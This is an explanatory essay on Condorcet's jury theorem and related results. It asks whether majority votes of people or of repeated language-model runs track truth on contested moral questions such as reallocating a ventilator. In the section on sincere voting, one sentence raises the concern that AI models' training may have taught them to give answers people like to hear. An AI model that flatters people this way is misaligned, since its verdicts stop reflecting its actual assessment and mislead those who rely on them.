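# Does combining many human or AI verdicts on contested moral and philosophical questions bring us closer to the truth?

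## Condorcet's theorem and what it assumes

Groups often settle a question by combining their members' answers. Juries and panels of judges vote, and committees average scores. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians have studied when the combined answer is more likely to be true than a single member's. Their results are called jury theorems, and most applications concern courts and democracies. More recently, engineers have begun to put the same question to an AI system many times, or to several systems, and keep the most common answer. It is fairly easy to test whether this brings us closer to the truth when someone can check the answer, but much harder for disputed questions of ethics and philosophy, where nobody can.

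A hospital has a single ventilator. One patient is on it, and a second arrives who is far more likely than the first to survive with it. May the doctors move the ventilator to the second patient? Suppose 100 people answer and 62 say yes, while a language model is asked the same question 100 times and 91 of its answers are yes. A language model, or model for short, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to the words that could come next. It writes by choosing among those words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Each answer is called a sample. The sampling temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters. Answers are almost identical when it is near zero and vary more as it rises.

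Each of these 200 answers is a verdict, meaning one voter's answer to a question, where the voter may be a person, a model or one run of a model. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many verdicts into one. The most familiar rule, majority vote, gives "yes" for both groups here. Is that "yes" more likely to be true than one thoughtful person's verdict? Do the 91 runs count for more than the 62 people?

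We can check the answers to some questions directly. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton came across a competition at a cattle fair in which people guessed the slaughtered weight of an ox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reports that the median guess came within 0.8 percent of the true weight and did far better than the individual guesses. Galton could measure the error because somebody weighed the ox. We can also check sums, and forecasts once their dates have passed. When answers can be checked, we can count how often each voter is right and decide how far to trust the next verdict.

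The ventilator case has no equivalent of scales to check the answer. Hospitals keep records of its factual parts, such as each patient's chance of survival, but it is also a normative question, meaning one about what is right, good or reasonable rather than what is the case. If one answer is correct, something independent of the vote must make it correct, which we can call the correctness standard. Nobody can check the 200 verdicts against that standard, so any trust in the majority has to come from an argument about the voters.

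### What Condorcet proved

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, who published it in a 1785 essay on applying probability to majority decisions. A law that passes without unanimity forces some people to live under an opinion they do not share, and Condorcet held that only a very high probability of truth could justify this. His answer was that if each voter is more likely than not to decide correctly, then the more voters there are, "the greater the probability of the truth of the decision" (translated in Block 1998, *Truth and Probability*).

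Later authors put the result into modern form. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that one of them is correct. Each voter is correct with the same probability p, which is greater than one half; p is the voter's competence. The voters' errors are independent, so that one voter's being right or wrong tells nothing about whether another is. And everyone votes for the answer they believe. Then the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group, and it approaches certainty as the group grows without limit. (Mathematicians usually take odd-sized groups, to rule out ties.)

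Three voters are enough to see it work. Siscoe, in *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy*, sets p at 0.6 and lists the ways in which a majority can be right. Two particular voters are right and the third is wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and there are three such pairs. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The total is 0.648, a little better than the 0.6 of a single voter. With p at 0.4 the same sum gives 3 × 0.096 + 0.064 = 0.352, which is worse than one voter alone. For any odd number n of voters the formula is

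P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where k is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k voters are the correct ones. At p = 0.6, 25 voters reach about 0.85.

| Competence p | 1 voter | 3 voters | 25 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.846 | 0.979 | almost 1 |
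| 0.51 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.540 | 0.580 | 0.737 |
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.154 | 0.021 | almost 0 |

Each enlargement helps because the new voters are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. Two voters added to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the majority leads by one vote and both vote against it. When the lead is one vote, the majority is wrong with probability 1 − p and right with probability p. In these cases, the new voters therefore correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p) × p² and overturn a right one with probability p × (1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p is between one half and 1.

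The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty because of the law of large numbers, by which the share of successes in many independent trials settles near the probability of success in each. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, explain this with a fair coin. A hundred tosses may well give 60 heads and 40 tails, whereas a thousand might give 530 and 470, which is further from an even split in absolute numbers but closer as a proportion. Voters with a competence of 0.6 behave like a coin biased toward the truth. Their share of correct votes averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). For 25 voters the standard deviation is about 0.10, so one half lies one standard deviation below the average, and the majority is wrong roughly one time in six. For 100 voters it is about 0.05, so one half lies two standard deviations below the average, and the majority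 is rarely wrong. At p = 0.51 the average is so close to one half that it takes some 2,500 voters for the gap to equal even one standard deviation.

### When each voter is more likely wrong than right

The same reasoning counts against large groups when voters are more often wrong than right. If each voter's chance of being correct, p, is 0.4, the share of correct votes settles near 0.4 as the group grows, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong. A single voter is then more likely to be right than a larger group. If p is exactly one half, group size makes no difference.

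Condorcet warned that a very large assembly cannot consist of very enlightened people. Its members, he wrote, will probably combine much ignorance with much prejudice on many subjects, so a democratic constitution can be dangerous for a people without education (quoted in Peyre 2017, *Des mathématiques pour améliorer la démocratie*). According to Block, Condorcet preferred smaller assemblies for most societies and reserved large ones for those in which people were either equally enlightened or equally ignorant.

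Voters who are competent in general can still do badly on a particular question. A question is misleading if the available evidence or intuitions make each voter more likely to be wrong than right, and moral history may well contain some misleading questions. In *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the encyclopedia article, Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an argument that systematic incompetence is unstable, because voters who learn that they are usually wrong can reverse all their judgments and become usually right. The argument is reasonable for quizzes and forecasts, but it has much less force for the ventilator case, because voters need a set of questions with known answers to learn that they are usually wrong.

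The votes alone don't show whether the voters' average competence is above or below one half. Goodin observes in an article of his own that, on Condorcet's assumptions, a split of 60 to 40 among many voters implies an average competence of either 0.60 or 0.40. The 62 people in the example fit a competence near 0.62 if moving the ventilator is permissible, and near 0.38 if it is not. The 91 runs fit a competence of about 0.91 or about 0.09. A more lopsided vote makes the choice between the two readings matter more, but it doesn't help us decide which is correct.

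### What the assumptions ask of the voters

The assumption that philosophers dispute most in ethics is that there is a correct answer. For Condorcet, a correct decision in a trial convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. In an election, as Swetz and Barnett explain, it picks the candidate or law that would best serve the common good. Duncan Black, the economist who rediscovered Condorcet's work in the twentieth century, denied that elections have such a standard. On what List and Goodin call the procedural view of democracy, an outcome is right because a fair procedure produced it. The theorem does not apply on this view, because no outcome is correct independently of the procedure.

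Whether people answer with a preference or a judgment depends heavily on how the question is worded. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with the 2016 British referendum. Asking voters whether they "prefer" to remain in the European Union collects preferences, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" calls for a judgment that could be mistaken. The actual ballot asked what the country "should" do, which people can take either way. A survey on the ventilator has the same ambiguity. "Would you move it?" and "Is it permissible to move it?" may draw different answers, and only the second clearly calls for a verdict that could be true or false.

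Competence, the probability that a voter is right, has to exceed one half, and in the simplest version of the theorem it has to be the same for everyone. When competence varies, adding voters who are better than chance can make the majority less reliable than its best member. For example, if one voter is right with probability 0.9 and two others are each right with probability 0.6, the majority of the three is right with probability 0.792.

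The theorem requires votes to be independent, and voting separately does not guarantee this. People who have never met may still have relied on the same evidence or had the same schooling, and all runs of one model share the same training. John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough for the theorem to apply.

The theorem also assumes that people vote sincerely, but even voters who all want the correct outcome can have a reason to vote against their own belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a nine-member jury. A juror who believes the defendant is guilty realizes that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, which makes innocence more likely than she had supposed, so she votes to acquit. If everyone reasons this way, the jury unanimously acquits a defendant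 whom every member believes guilty. This reasoning undermines itself because it relies on the other jurors voting sincerely. But game theorists find that sincere voting by everyone is generally not an equilibrium either, because some voter could do better by voting differently. In a large group, though, a single vote is so unlikely to be decisive that even a slight preference for speaking one's mind outweighs the strategic considerations. Someone answering an ethics survey, where no decision follows, has even less reason to vote strategically. AI models raise a different concern, because their training may have taught them to give the answers people like to hear.

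### More than two options

Many moral questions have more than two answers. Moving the ventilator might be obligatory, merely permissible, or forbidden, and perhaps no answer gets half of the votes. The usual rule then is plurality, where the option with the most votes wins. List and Goodin proved a version of the theorem for this rule. If votes are independent and each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than to choose any given wrong one, the correct option is more likely to win than any other, and its probability of winning approaches certainty as the group grows. This holds even if each voter's probability of choosing correctly is well below one half.

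The main step of the proof is to take any vote count in which a wrong option wins and swap that option's total with the correct option's. The correct option wins in the new count, which is more probable than the original because each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than the wrong one. Every possible win for the wrong option therefore has a more probable counterpart in which the correct option wins.

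Accuracy can rise slowly as voters are added. If each voter has a 0.40 probability of choosing the correct option and probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 of choosing its two rivals, List and Goodin calculate that the correct option is the sole winner with probability 0.410 among 11 voters, 0.692 among 101 and 0.965 among 1,001. The most likely winner can therefore have less than an even chance of winning outright, as it does among 11 voters. Voters must also be more likely to choose the correct option than its strongest rival. If 40 percent of voters tend toward the truth and 45 percent toward one attractive mistake, the mistake almost certainly wins once the group is large enough, even though 40 percent is better than random choice among three. Rules that use each voter's full ranking of the options do somewhat better than plurality. With 51 voters and probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, plurality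 picks the correct option with probability 0.666, while four such rules do so with probabilities between 0.737 and 0.775. The gap nearly disappears when voters are more competent.

David Estlund objected that the competence assumption can also fail because of how a question divides the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a version of this objection with a panel that must judge whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Experts will tend to deny the proposition even when it is true, because it is so specific. Similarly, a majority would tend to answer "no" to "Is this one detailed theory of ethics correct?" even if the theory were true. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the problem arises only when one option is much more specific than the other, and that voters may still be right more often than not across all such questions. Both points seem correct,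 and they suggest taking some care in writing the options.

When the verdicts are numbers, the natural way to combine them is to average them. By the law of large numbers, the average again approaches the true value as more estimates are added, provided that the estimates are independent, have the same distribution and are unbiased, meaning that their errors average to zero. The absence of bias corresponds to the assumption in voting that p is above one half. If everyone errs in the same direction, say by giving too little weight to the interests of strangers, the average converges on a wrong value.

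### Two claims about large groups

Condorcet's conclusion contains two distinct claims, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the growing-reliability thesis and the infallibility thesis. The first is that larger groups are more likely to be correct than smaller groups or single individuals. The second is that the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. Condorcet's assumptions imply both claims, but weaker assumptions often imply only one.

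If voters differ in competence but their average competence is above one half, the probability that the majority is right still approaches one as the group becomes very large. Adding particular voters can lower that probability, however, as in the example of the expert with two weaker colleagues. If something can mislead all the voters at once, adding voters may still help, but the probability levels off below one. For plurality votes among three or more options, List and Goodin proved that the probability of a correct result approaches one, but it is still a conjecture that it rises steadily as voters are added.

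Dietrich and Spiekermann defend growing reliability but reject infallibility for almost every real application. They add that the stronger thesis has harmed the weaker one by making the whole subject look naive. The difference matters little to a hospital ethics committee, which will never have ten thousand members and would be content to know that nine people judge better than one. But the hospital could cheaply order ten thousand runs of a model. If infallibility held for those runs, with each one right more than half the time, the doctors could settle the ventilator question for the price of the computing time.

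## What would make a moral verdict correct, and whether voters can find it

Ten thousand verdicts can settle on the truth about the ventilator only if that truth exists before anyone votes. If the vote itself made the move permissible, every majority would be right by definition, however careless its members, and competence would mean nothing. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this independent standard of correctness need not exist apart from all human thought. People can construct it themselves, as long as they do so before the vote.

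Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral verdict correct, and the theorem doesn't settle the question. Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, observes that it works equally well with conceptions of the public good from Aristotle, Locke, Rousseau, Mill and Rawls. If voters are on average slightly better than chance at telling which policy best protects life, liberty and possessions, as Locke wanted, a large majority will almost certainly choose that policy. The same is true of Rawls's principles of justice, which allow large inequalities only where the worst-off gain from them. But where the two standards favor opposite policies, a voter who is right by Locke's standard with probability 0.6 is right by Rawls's with probability 0.4, so a vote that is excellent evidence of which policy meets Locke's standard can be badly misleading about which meets Rawls's.

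### What a majority would track

Moral realists hold that moral questions have answers that do not depend on anybody's beliefs, wishes or point of view. On this view, if discrimination against women is wrong, it is wrong even in a society where everyone approves of it. Competent voters' verdicts would track such facts much as the guesses at Galton's cattle fair tracked the weight of the ox. Realism gives the theorem its most straightforward standard of correctness, but realists then have to explain how voters can detect facts that nobody can measure.

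A thinner notion of truth may be enough to begin with. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) uses "moral truth" only in the sense that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Anyone who thinks that anything is unjust accepts moral truths in this sense. This lets us assume that some answer is correct, but it gives us no reason to expect voters to find it.

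Constructivists hold that a procedure, usually an imaginary one, makes moral claims true. In the contractualist version that Estlund describes, a law is just if it fits principles to which nobody could object in an imagined meeting, where people defend their own interests but do not press them at unreasonable cost to others. The outcome of that meeting does not depend on any actual vote, so it can serve as a standard. An actual vote is a poor imitation of the meeting, because the single victim of a cruel proposal could block it in the meeting but can be outvoted in an election. If people in a poll consider only their own prospects, the patient already on the ventilator has only one vote. A majority would track the contractualist standard only if voters asked themselves what everyone could accept.

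Conventionalists hold that moral norms are social constructions that vary between communities, and that a verdict is correct if the relevant community's norms support it. Voters then face something like a sociological question. Most people know a good deal about the norms they live under, so their competence plausibly exceeds one half. But the 62 people who said yes would have discovered only a fact about their own community, and a majority elsewhere could correctly say no.

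Majoritarians start from the fact that people within one community hold different values. In their view, different answers are correct from different points of view, and the community should adopt the one that is correct from the majority's point of view. The majority can still vote for the wrong answer, because people can misjudge what their own values imply. For instance, if most voters have the wrong idea of the second patient's chances, they may vote for something they would reject if they knew more.

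Other philosophers deny that there are moral facts for voters to track. Expressivists think that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude such as disapproval. Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to describe facts that do not exist, so no act is right or wrong. On either view, a large vote measures only the voters' attitudes or beliefs. Expressivists can still call a moral claim true in Estlund's minimal sense, but it is then harder to say what a competent voter is good at detecting.

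In *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, Horn (2025) rejects the idea that a policy can be correct independently of what citizens want. On this account, votes express wishes, and elections are valuable because they let governments try to satisfy those wishes. Horn borrows the philosopher Everett Hall's postulate that whatever a person freely chooses is good and counts equally with anyone else's free choice. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has objected that people campaign and argue before they vote, which would be strange if no option were truly better. Her point shows that people treat political questions as having answers, but not that such answers exist. Ronald Dworkin took a position in between, accepting that whether a town should build a sports center or a road may well depend on what the residents prefer, but denying that counting votes could settle whether capital punishment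 is appropriate. The ventilator case seems to be like capital punishment, since few people would say that the first patient's claim to the machine depends on how many bystanders want it moved.

### When voters answer about themselves

Another group of theorems, going back to Nicholas Miller's work in 1986, drops the assumption that all voters are judging the same fact. Suppose a hospital asks local residents whether a rule that gives ventilators to the patients with the best chances would be good for them personally. Whether each answer is correct depends on a fact about the resident who gives it. We can then call the rule collectively correct if it is good for most residents.

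If the rule would benefit 60 percent of residents, and everyone judges their own case correctly with probability 0.7, the expected share of yes votes is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The mistakes shrink the lead but don't reverse it, so a large enough group will almost certainly vote yes. This depends on the winners and losers being about equally good judges. If the winners are right with probability 0.55 and the losers with probability 0.9, the expected yes share falls to 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the majority votes against a rule that would benefit most residents.

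The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the deeper worry that this standard counts people but ignores how much they have at stake. A rule that saves 60 percent of residents a little money but kills the other 40 percent would meet this standard. A theorem by Marcus Pivato addresses the worry by adding up how good each option is for each person and treating the option with the highest total as correct. Under either standard, adding voters can change which option is correct. Anyone who draws a moral conclusion from such a vote must also already accept that the right option is the one that benefits most people, or the one with the highest total benefit, and the voters were not asked about that assumption.

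### Schamberger's dilemma

Goodin and Spiekermann, in *An epistemic theory of democracy*, argue that jury theorems apply to many decisions of real democracies. They think that realism, conventionalism or majoritarianism could each supply the standard of correctness that the theorems require. The philosopher Christoph Schamberger replies that none of the three is adequate, because each leaves some other assumption of the theorems unmet. The argument is about legislatures, but it is also an attempt to test moral competence without first deciding which moral answers are correct.

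Schamberger argues from the disagreement among parliaments that if moral realism is true, either legislators are not competent or some other assumption of the theorem fails. If realism is true, moral facts neither change from year to year nor differ from country to country. Under the theorem's assumptions, a parliament of 600 members who are each right with probability 0.55 would have a correct majority more than 99 percent of the time. Two such parliaments facing the same question would agree at least 98 percent of the time, and ten would be unanimous at least 90 percent of the time. But some parliaments legalize same-sex marriage, euthanasia or certain drugs while others refuse, and economic policy swings back and forth as governments change.

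Now suppose that correctness depends on the community's norms or on what most people consider right. Disagreement between countries is then not a problem, and legislators can probably identify the correct option because they can read opinion polls. But the theorem also requires that they vote for it. Some do, while others follow their conscience, their idea of the national interest or their party.

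A majority vote can go wrong when some people vote for their own interest and others vote for the common good. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells an example from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. Option A is in the interest of 40 percent of voters, and only 20 percent of voters believe it serves the common good. The 40 percent vote for their own interest. The other 60 percent vote for what they think is the common good, and a fifth of them choose A. Option A wins with 40 + 12 = 52 percent, although it serves only a minority and most people think it is bad for the community.

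Even if voters are more public-spirited than this, that doesn't help the conventionalist. Someone who votes for the common good as they see it, against the prevailing norms, is sincere but isn't answering the question of what those norms require. When Estlund asks students, they overwhelmingly say that they vote for the common good themselves but that most people vote selfishly.

In one of several replies that Schamberger considers on behalf of realism, defenders of democracy claim only that it is more reliable than other systems, and point out that democracies agree with one another more than dictatorships do. Schamberger grants that they do, but denies that this saves even the weaker claim. That seems too strict. If two parliaments are each right with probability q, and err independently of each other, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability q² + (1 − q)². At q = 0.7 this is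 only 0.58. We should therefore expect frequent disagreement between parliaments that are right fairly often, so such disagreement refutes only the near-certainty that follows from Condorcet's strict assumptions. An agreement rate of 58 percent is no evidence for democracy either, since parliaments that are right with probability 0.3 would agree just as often.

Perhaps democracies are still young and will converge as they mature, as the growing number of countries that allow same-sex marriage suggests. Schamberger answers that civil rights are a special case, that economic and social policy shows no such trend, and that countries can converge on a mistake, as with the spread of nationalism and of restrictions on immigration and asylum. Countries can indeed converge on a mistake, but this example depends on a moral judgment about those policies, which Schamberger supports by saying that most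 political philosophers presumably disapprove of them.

Schamberger takes most seriously the reply that the same moral principles can require different laws in different circumstances. A rich country with a stagnant economy may be right to raise public spending when a heavily indebted one would be wrong to. Schamberger accepts this but doubts that it explains much of the differences between countries' laws. Suppose the members of the British Parliament and the US Congress traded places permanently, after years of getting to know each other's countries. The British would probably raise American spending on health care, cut the military budget and shorten most prison sentences. If circumstances explained the existing policies, the British would keep them.

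The thought experiment is plausible, but it is a guess about what the politicians would do. It is more convincing for questions like capital punishment, where national circumstances seem to matter little, than for budgets. Also, Goodin and Spiekermann call a decision correct if it selects the best of the options on the agenda, so two parliaments that vote on different bills can both be correct even when their laws differ.

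People's acceptance of a law might also count in its favor, and acceptance varies between countries. Schamberger allows that it counts for something, but not enough to make one country right to legalize euthanasia and another right to punish it. One could also reply that politicians vote with re-election in mind, but this concedes the point, because they are then no longer trying to track moral facts. Schamberger leaves realists one way out, which is to hold that moral facts are extremely sensitive to local conditions. They would then have to give up the claim that the theorem suits almost any theory of ethics.

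The argument against conventionalism and majoritarianism applies less well to surveys, because it depends on the motives of politicians and a researcher can tell respondents exactly which question to answer. If we ask 100 people whether their community's norms permit moving the ventilator, most will probably know and have no reason to lie. Schamberger makes a separate objection that does apply to surveys. If a community's norms make a practice correct, anyone who condemns both the practice and the norms is mistaken. An abolitionist in a society whose norms supported slavery would then have been wrong by definition, which is hard to accept.

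### Could voters do worse than a coin?

Goodin and Spiekermann regard the competence assumption, that voters are more likely to be right than wrong, as modest. They argue that people with no information and no inclinations would vote at random, so a little relevant knowledge would raise their chance of being right above one half. They also find it hard to see how people in general could do worse than chance.

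Estlund thinks voters could easily do worse than chance, because people's opinions on different questions are connected, and a bad underlying system of beliefs will produce wrong answers again and again. In a society with systematically racist or sexist beliefs, voters could well do worse than a coin flip on matters of race and sex. Many past societies accepted slavery and the legal subordination of women. In 1959 about two thirds of the Swiss men who voted rejected giving women the vote in national elections, and in 1971 about two thirds accepted it. If women were entitled to the vote all along, the average competence of the voters in 1959 was about one third. Vox Publica's *Condorcet’s jury theorem and the truth on the web* notes that Condorcet was an abolitionist and an early defender of equal rights for women. He therefore had reason to think many of his contemporaries incompetent on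 both questions.

Estlund adds an argument that does not depend on history. Democrats and Republicans in Congress vote against each other on many issues. On issues where they always do, one party's competence is one minus the other's, so they cannot both exceed one half. If either party could be below one half because of bias or error, it is hardly absurd that the average member could be too.

Condorcet's model also fits poorly when people belong to fixed camps. Hawthorne compares two societies of 1,000 people. In the first, each person is right with probability 0.55. In the second, 550 people are always right and 450 are always wrong. Average competence is the same in both, but the majority in the second society is never wrong. If 550 people were always wrong instead, the majority would always be wrong. On long-standing moral disputes, people often resemble the second society more than the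 first, and polling more of them then gives a better estimate of which camp is larger.

Goodin and Spiekermann accept that prejudice lowers competence, but they hope that democracies reduce prejudice by giving every adult a vote, which makes the electorate more diverse. The historical cases give them some support, because enslaved people had no vote on slavery and Swiss women had none in 1959, and a vote of everyone affected might have gone differently. But a wider franchise cancels prejudices only if the new voters do not share them, and no franchise can include animals or people who are not yet born. Goodin and Spiekermann also discuss the Trump and Brexit campaigns as cases in which the conditions for good collective judgment broke down. To use this defense fairly, we need signs of a breakdown other than a result we dislike. Goodin and Spiekermann point to the number of lies told before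 the votes.

Much of this dispute comes from treating competence as general, when it depends on the class of questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. Nearly everyone is right that torturing people for fun is wrong, but we don't need a vote to settle that. Most questions that come to a vote are ones on which ordinary moral competence has failed to produce agreement, and Goodin and Spiekermann's optimism has the least support on these questions.

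### How wording changes competence

Estlund disputes the assumption that someone who knows nothing would be right half the time, which is part of the reason "better than a coin" sounds undemanding. He uses the old story of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. If they are asked whether the animal is an elephant, a coin would be right half the time. A man who has felt only a leg should say no, since the leg could belong to many other animals. He does worse than the coin even though he reasons well, because his answer is wrong. Estlund calls this the disjunction problem because "no" is a disjunction, a set of alternatives joined by "or" (a hippo, or a rhino, or a horse).

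The choice of options on the ballot can affect the ventilator question too. Suppose there are three views: moving the ventilator is obligatory, permissible but not required, or forbidden. Suppose "forbidden" is correct, and each voter holds it with probability 0.4 and each of the other views with probability 0.3. If the ballot lists all three, a plurality of 51 independent voters picks the correct view about two times in three. If the same voters, with the same views, are instead asked "May the doctors move the ventilator?", those who think moving it is obligatory and those who think it is merely permissible both say yes. Each voter then gives the correct answer, no, with probability 0.4, and the majority is right with a probability of only about 0.07.

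The wording can also make voters seem more reliable than they are. If "obligatory" were the correct view and voters chose it with probability 0.4, 70 percent of them would answer the same yes-or-no question correctly. We could also put each view to a separate vote, asking "this view or not?" If "forbidden" is correct, voters are right with probability 0.4 on that view and 0.7 on each of the other two, an average of 0.6. Dietrich and Spiekermann replied to Estlund that voters are right more often than not across such questions. Yet a large majority would reject each of the three views, including the correct one.

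Estlund concludes that no way of counting the options is privileged, so we may not assume any particular level of competence without argument. Listing every view on the ballot helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as a single view. If the ballot split "forbidden" into two options, one for people who think the first patient has a right to the machine and one for those who think removing it amounts to killing, each might get 20 percent, and "forbidden" would lose to a rival with 30 percent even if it were correct. We also can't tell how many of the 62 people who said yes think the move is obligatory and how many think it is merely permissible.

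### What we can test without an answer key

Scoring voters on contested moral questions requires an answer key. Whoever writes it has to take a side, so the score measures agreement with that person. Hawthorne points out that the theorem can hold without our knowing any individual's competence, as long as the average is high enough. But a hospital that wants to rely on the majority still needs some reason to believe the average is high enough.

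Consistency is the easiest thing to check. Suppose we ask people the same yes-or-no question in two wordings that mean the same, and a share d of them give opposite answers. Those who switch are right exactly once, and the others are right both times or neither time, so the group's average competence must lie between d/2 and 1 − d/2. If 30 percent switch, it lies between 0.15 and 0.85. Inconsistency lowers the maximum possible competence, but even perfect consistency cannot show that voters are right more than half the time, because people can be consistently wrong.

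We can also test whether verdicts respond to things that should not matter. If a majority would move the ventilator for a white patient but not for an otherwise identical black one, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. This assumes that race is irrelevant, which few people would dispute.

We can check whether voters know the relevant facts, such as each patient's chances of survival. If well-informed people vote differently from the rest, that is some reason to give their verdicts more weight, but a limited one, because someone can know the chances without knowing how much they should count. In discussing whether educated citizens should have extra votes, Estlund also warns that these citizens may share biases that do more harm than their education does good.

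Finally, we could score voters on moral questions that hardly anyone now disputes, such as whether slavery is wrong. This assumes only the safest moral answers. But people today grew up with these answers, so a high score is weak evidence of how well they judge questions that are still open. We would learn more from knowing who condemned slavery while most people around them accepted it, and how they reached that view. Testing voters at the time on the moral questions that everyone then agreed about would not have identified those people.

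## How shared causes of error limit a majority

Voters who generally judge well, and who vote without consulting one another, can still all get the same question wrong because they share misleading evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime and that every juror finds it convincing evidence of guilt. Suppose instead that we know a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. We would infer that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's independence assumption, learning the first ten votes would not change our estimate of how likely the eleventh juror is to acquit.

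A common cause is something that shapes several voters' verdicts at once, and evidence is one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds influences on how people think, such as a shared language or method, and circumstances unrelated to the question, such as a hot room. All of these could affect the ventilator survey. The 100 people read the same description of the two patients, and most of them may have grown up with the idea that taking something away from a person is worse than not giving it. The 100 runs of the model have even more in common, because the same training shaped them all.

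The error correlation, ρ (rho), measures how much voters tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 if one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely, and 1 if the voters are always right or wrong together. Common causes usually make it positive, because when one voter is wrong, it is more likely that something misled the others too. It can also be negative, as when exactly one of three voters is wrong on each question. If each is equally likely to be wrong, each is right two-thirds of the time, but the majority is always right.

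### How many independent voters a group is worth

To see what correlation does to a vote, score each verdict 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A voter with competence p then has a score with variance p(1 − p). If every pair of voters has the same correlation ρ, the covariance of each pair is ρp(1 − p). The variance of the total score is the sum of the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Dividing the total by n gives the share of correct votes, so we divide its variance by n²:

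Variance of the vote share = p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent voters, ρ is 0 and the variance of the vote share is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks toward zero as the group grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρp(1 − p). When p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, for example, the standard deviation of the vote share is about 0.28 for 25 voters, compared with 0.10 if they were independent, and adding more voters cannot bring it below about 0.27. The average share of correct votes is only 0.10 above one half, so the majority will often be wrong.

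We can now ask how many independent voters would have a vote share that varies as much as this group's. Setting p(1 − p)/m equal to the variance above and solving for m gives

Effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is positive, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, 25 voters count as about 3.

| Voters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
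| 25 | 25 | 11.4 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same formula for any group of fallible problem-solvers, human or machine, and concludes that a group made by copying one solver keeps that solver's blind spots however large it becomes. The table suggests that a hospital should look for voters with different blind spots before adding more of the same kind. At ρ = 0.3, going from 100 voters to 10,000 adds almost nothing, whereas reducing ρ to 0.1 nearly triples the number of independent voters to which the first 100 are equivalent.

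We cannot directly measure the error correlation ρ on contested questions, because that requires knowing which answers are right. We can easily measure how often voters agree, but competence and shared error both produce agreement. Two voters who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² + 2ρp(1 − p). If they agree on 82 percent of questions, they could be independent voters who are each right 90 percent of the time, or voters who are each right only 60 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.625.

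The effective number also doesn't capture the direction of the shared error. It measures how much the vote share varies around its average, but not how often that variation makes the majority wrong. We have to look at individual questions to find that out.

### Which questions a large majority gets right

Suppose we hold fixed everything the voters share on a particular question, including the evidence, the wording and their schooling. They then differ only in private ways, such as how carefully each person reads or which consideration comes to mind first. If they don't influence one another, their remaining errors are independent. This follows from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, which holds that things that don't affect each other become independent once we fix all their common causes.

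Each question then has its own p, the probability that a voter gets it right, and the law of large numbers applies to each question separately. As before, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right if p is above one half and almost certainly wrong if p is below it. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy over a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions on which p exceeds one half, plus half the share on which p is exactly one half.

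The majority of a very large group can be more or less accurate than a single voter, depending on how p varies across questions. In a mostly easy set, voters have p = 0.8 on 80 percent of the questions and p = 0.3 on the other 20 percent. A single voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, and the majority is right with probability 0.80. In a mostly misleading set, voters have p = 0.9 on 40 percent of the questions and p = 0.4 on the other 60 percent. A single voter is right with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60, but the majority is right with probability only 0.40.

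| Voters | Mostly easy set | Mostly misleading set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.760 | 0.600 |
| 9 | 0.804 | 0.560 |
| 25 | 0.803 | 0.492 |
| 101 | 0.800 | 0.413 |
| No limit | 0.800 | 0.400 |

Voters in the mostly misleading set are right more often than not, as Condorcet required. Their majority fails because they are right mostly on questions that nearly everyone gets right, where voting adds little. On the remaining questions, each voter is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong. Even in the mostly easy set, nearly all the benefit comes from the first nine voters. Accuracy peaks at 0.807 with 13 voters and then falls back to 0.80, because larger groups get wrong the few misleading questions that smaller groups get right by luck.

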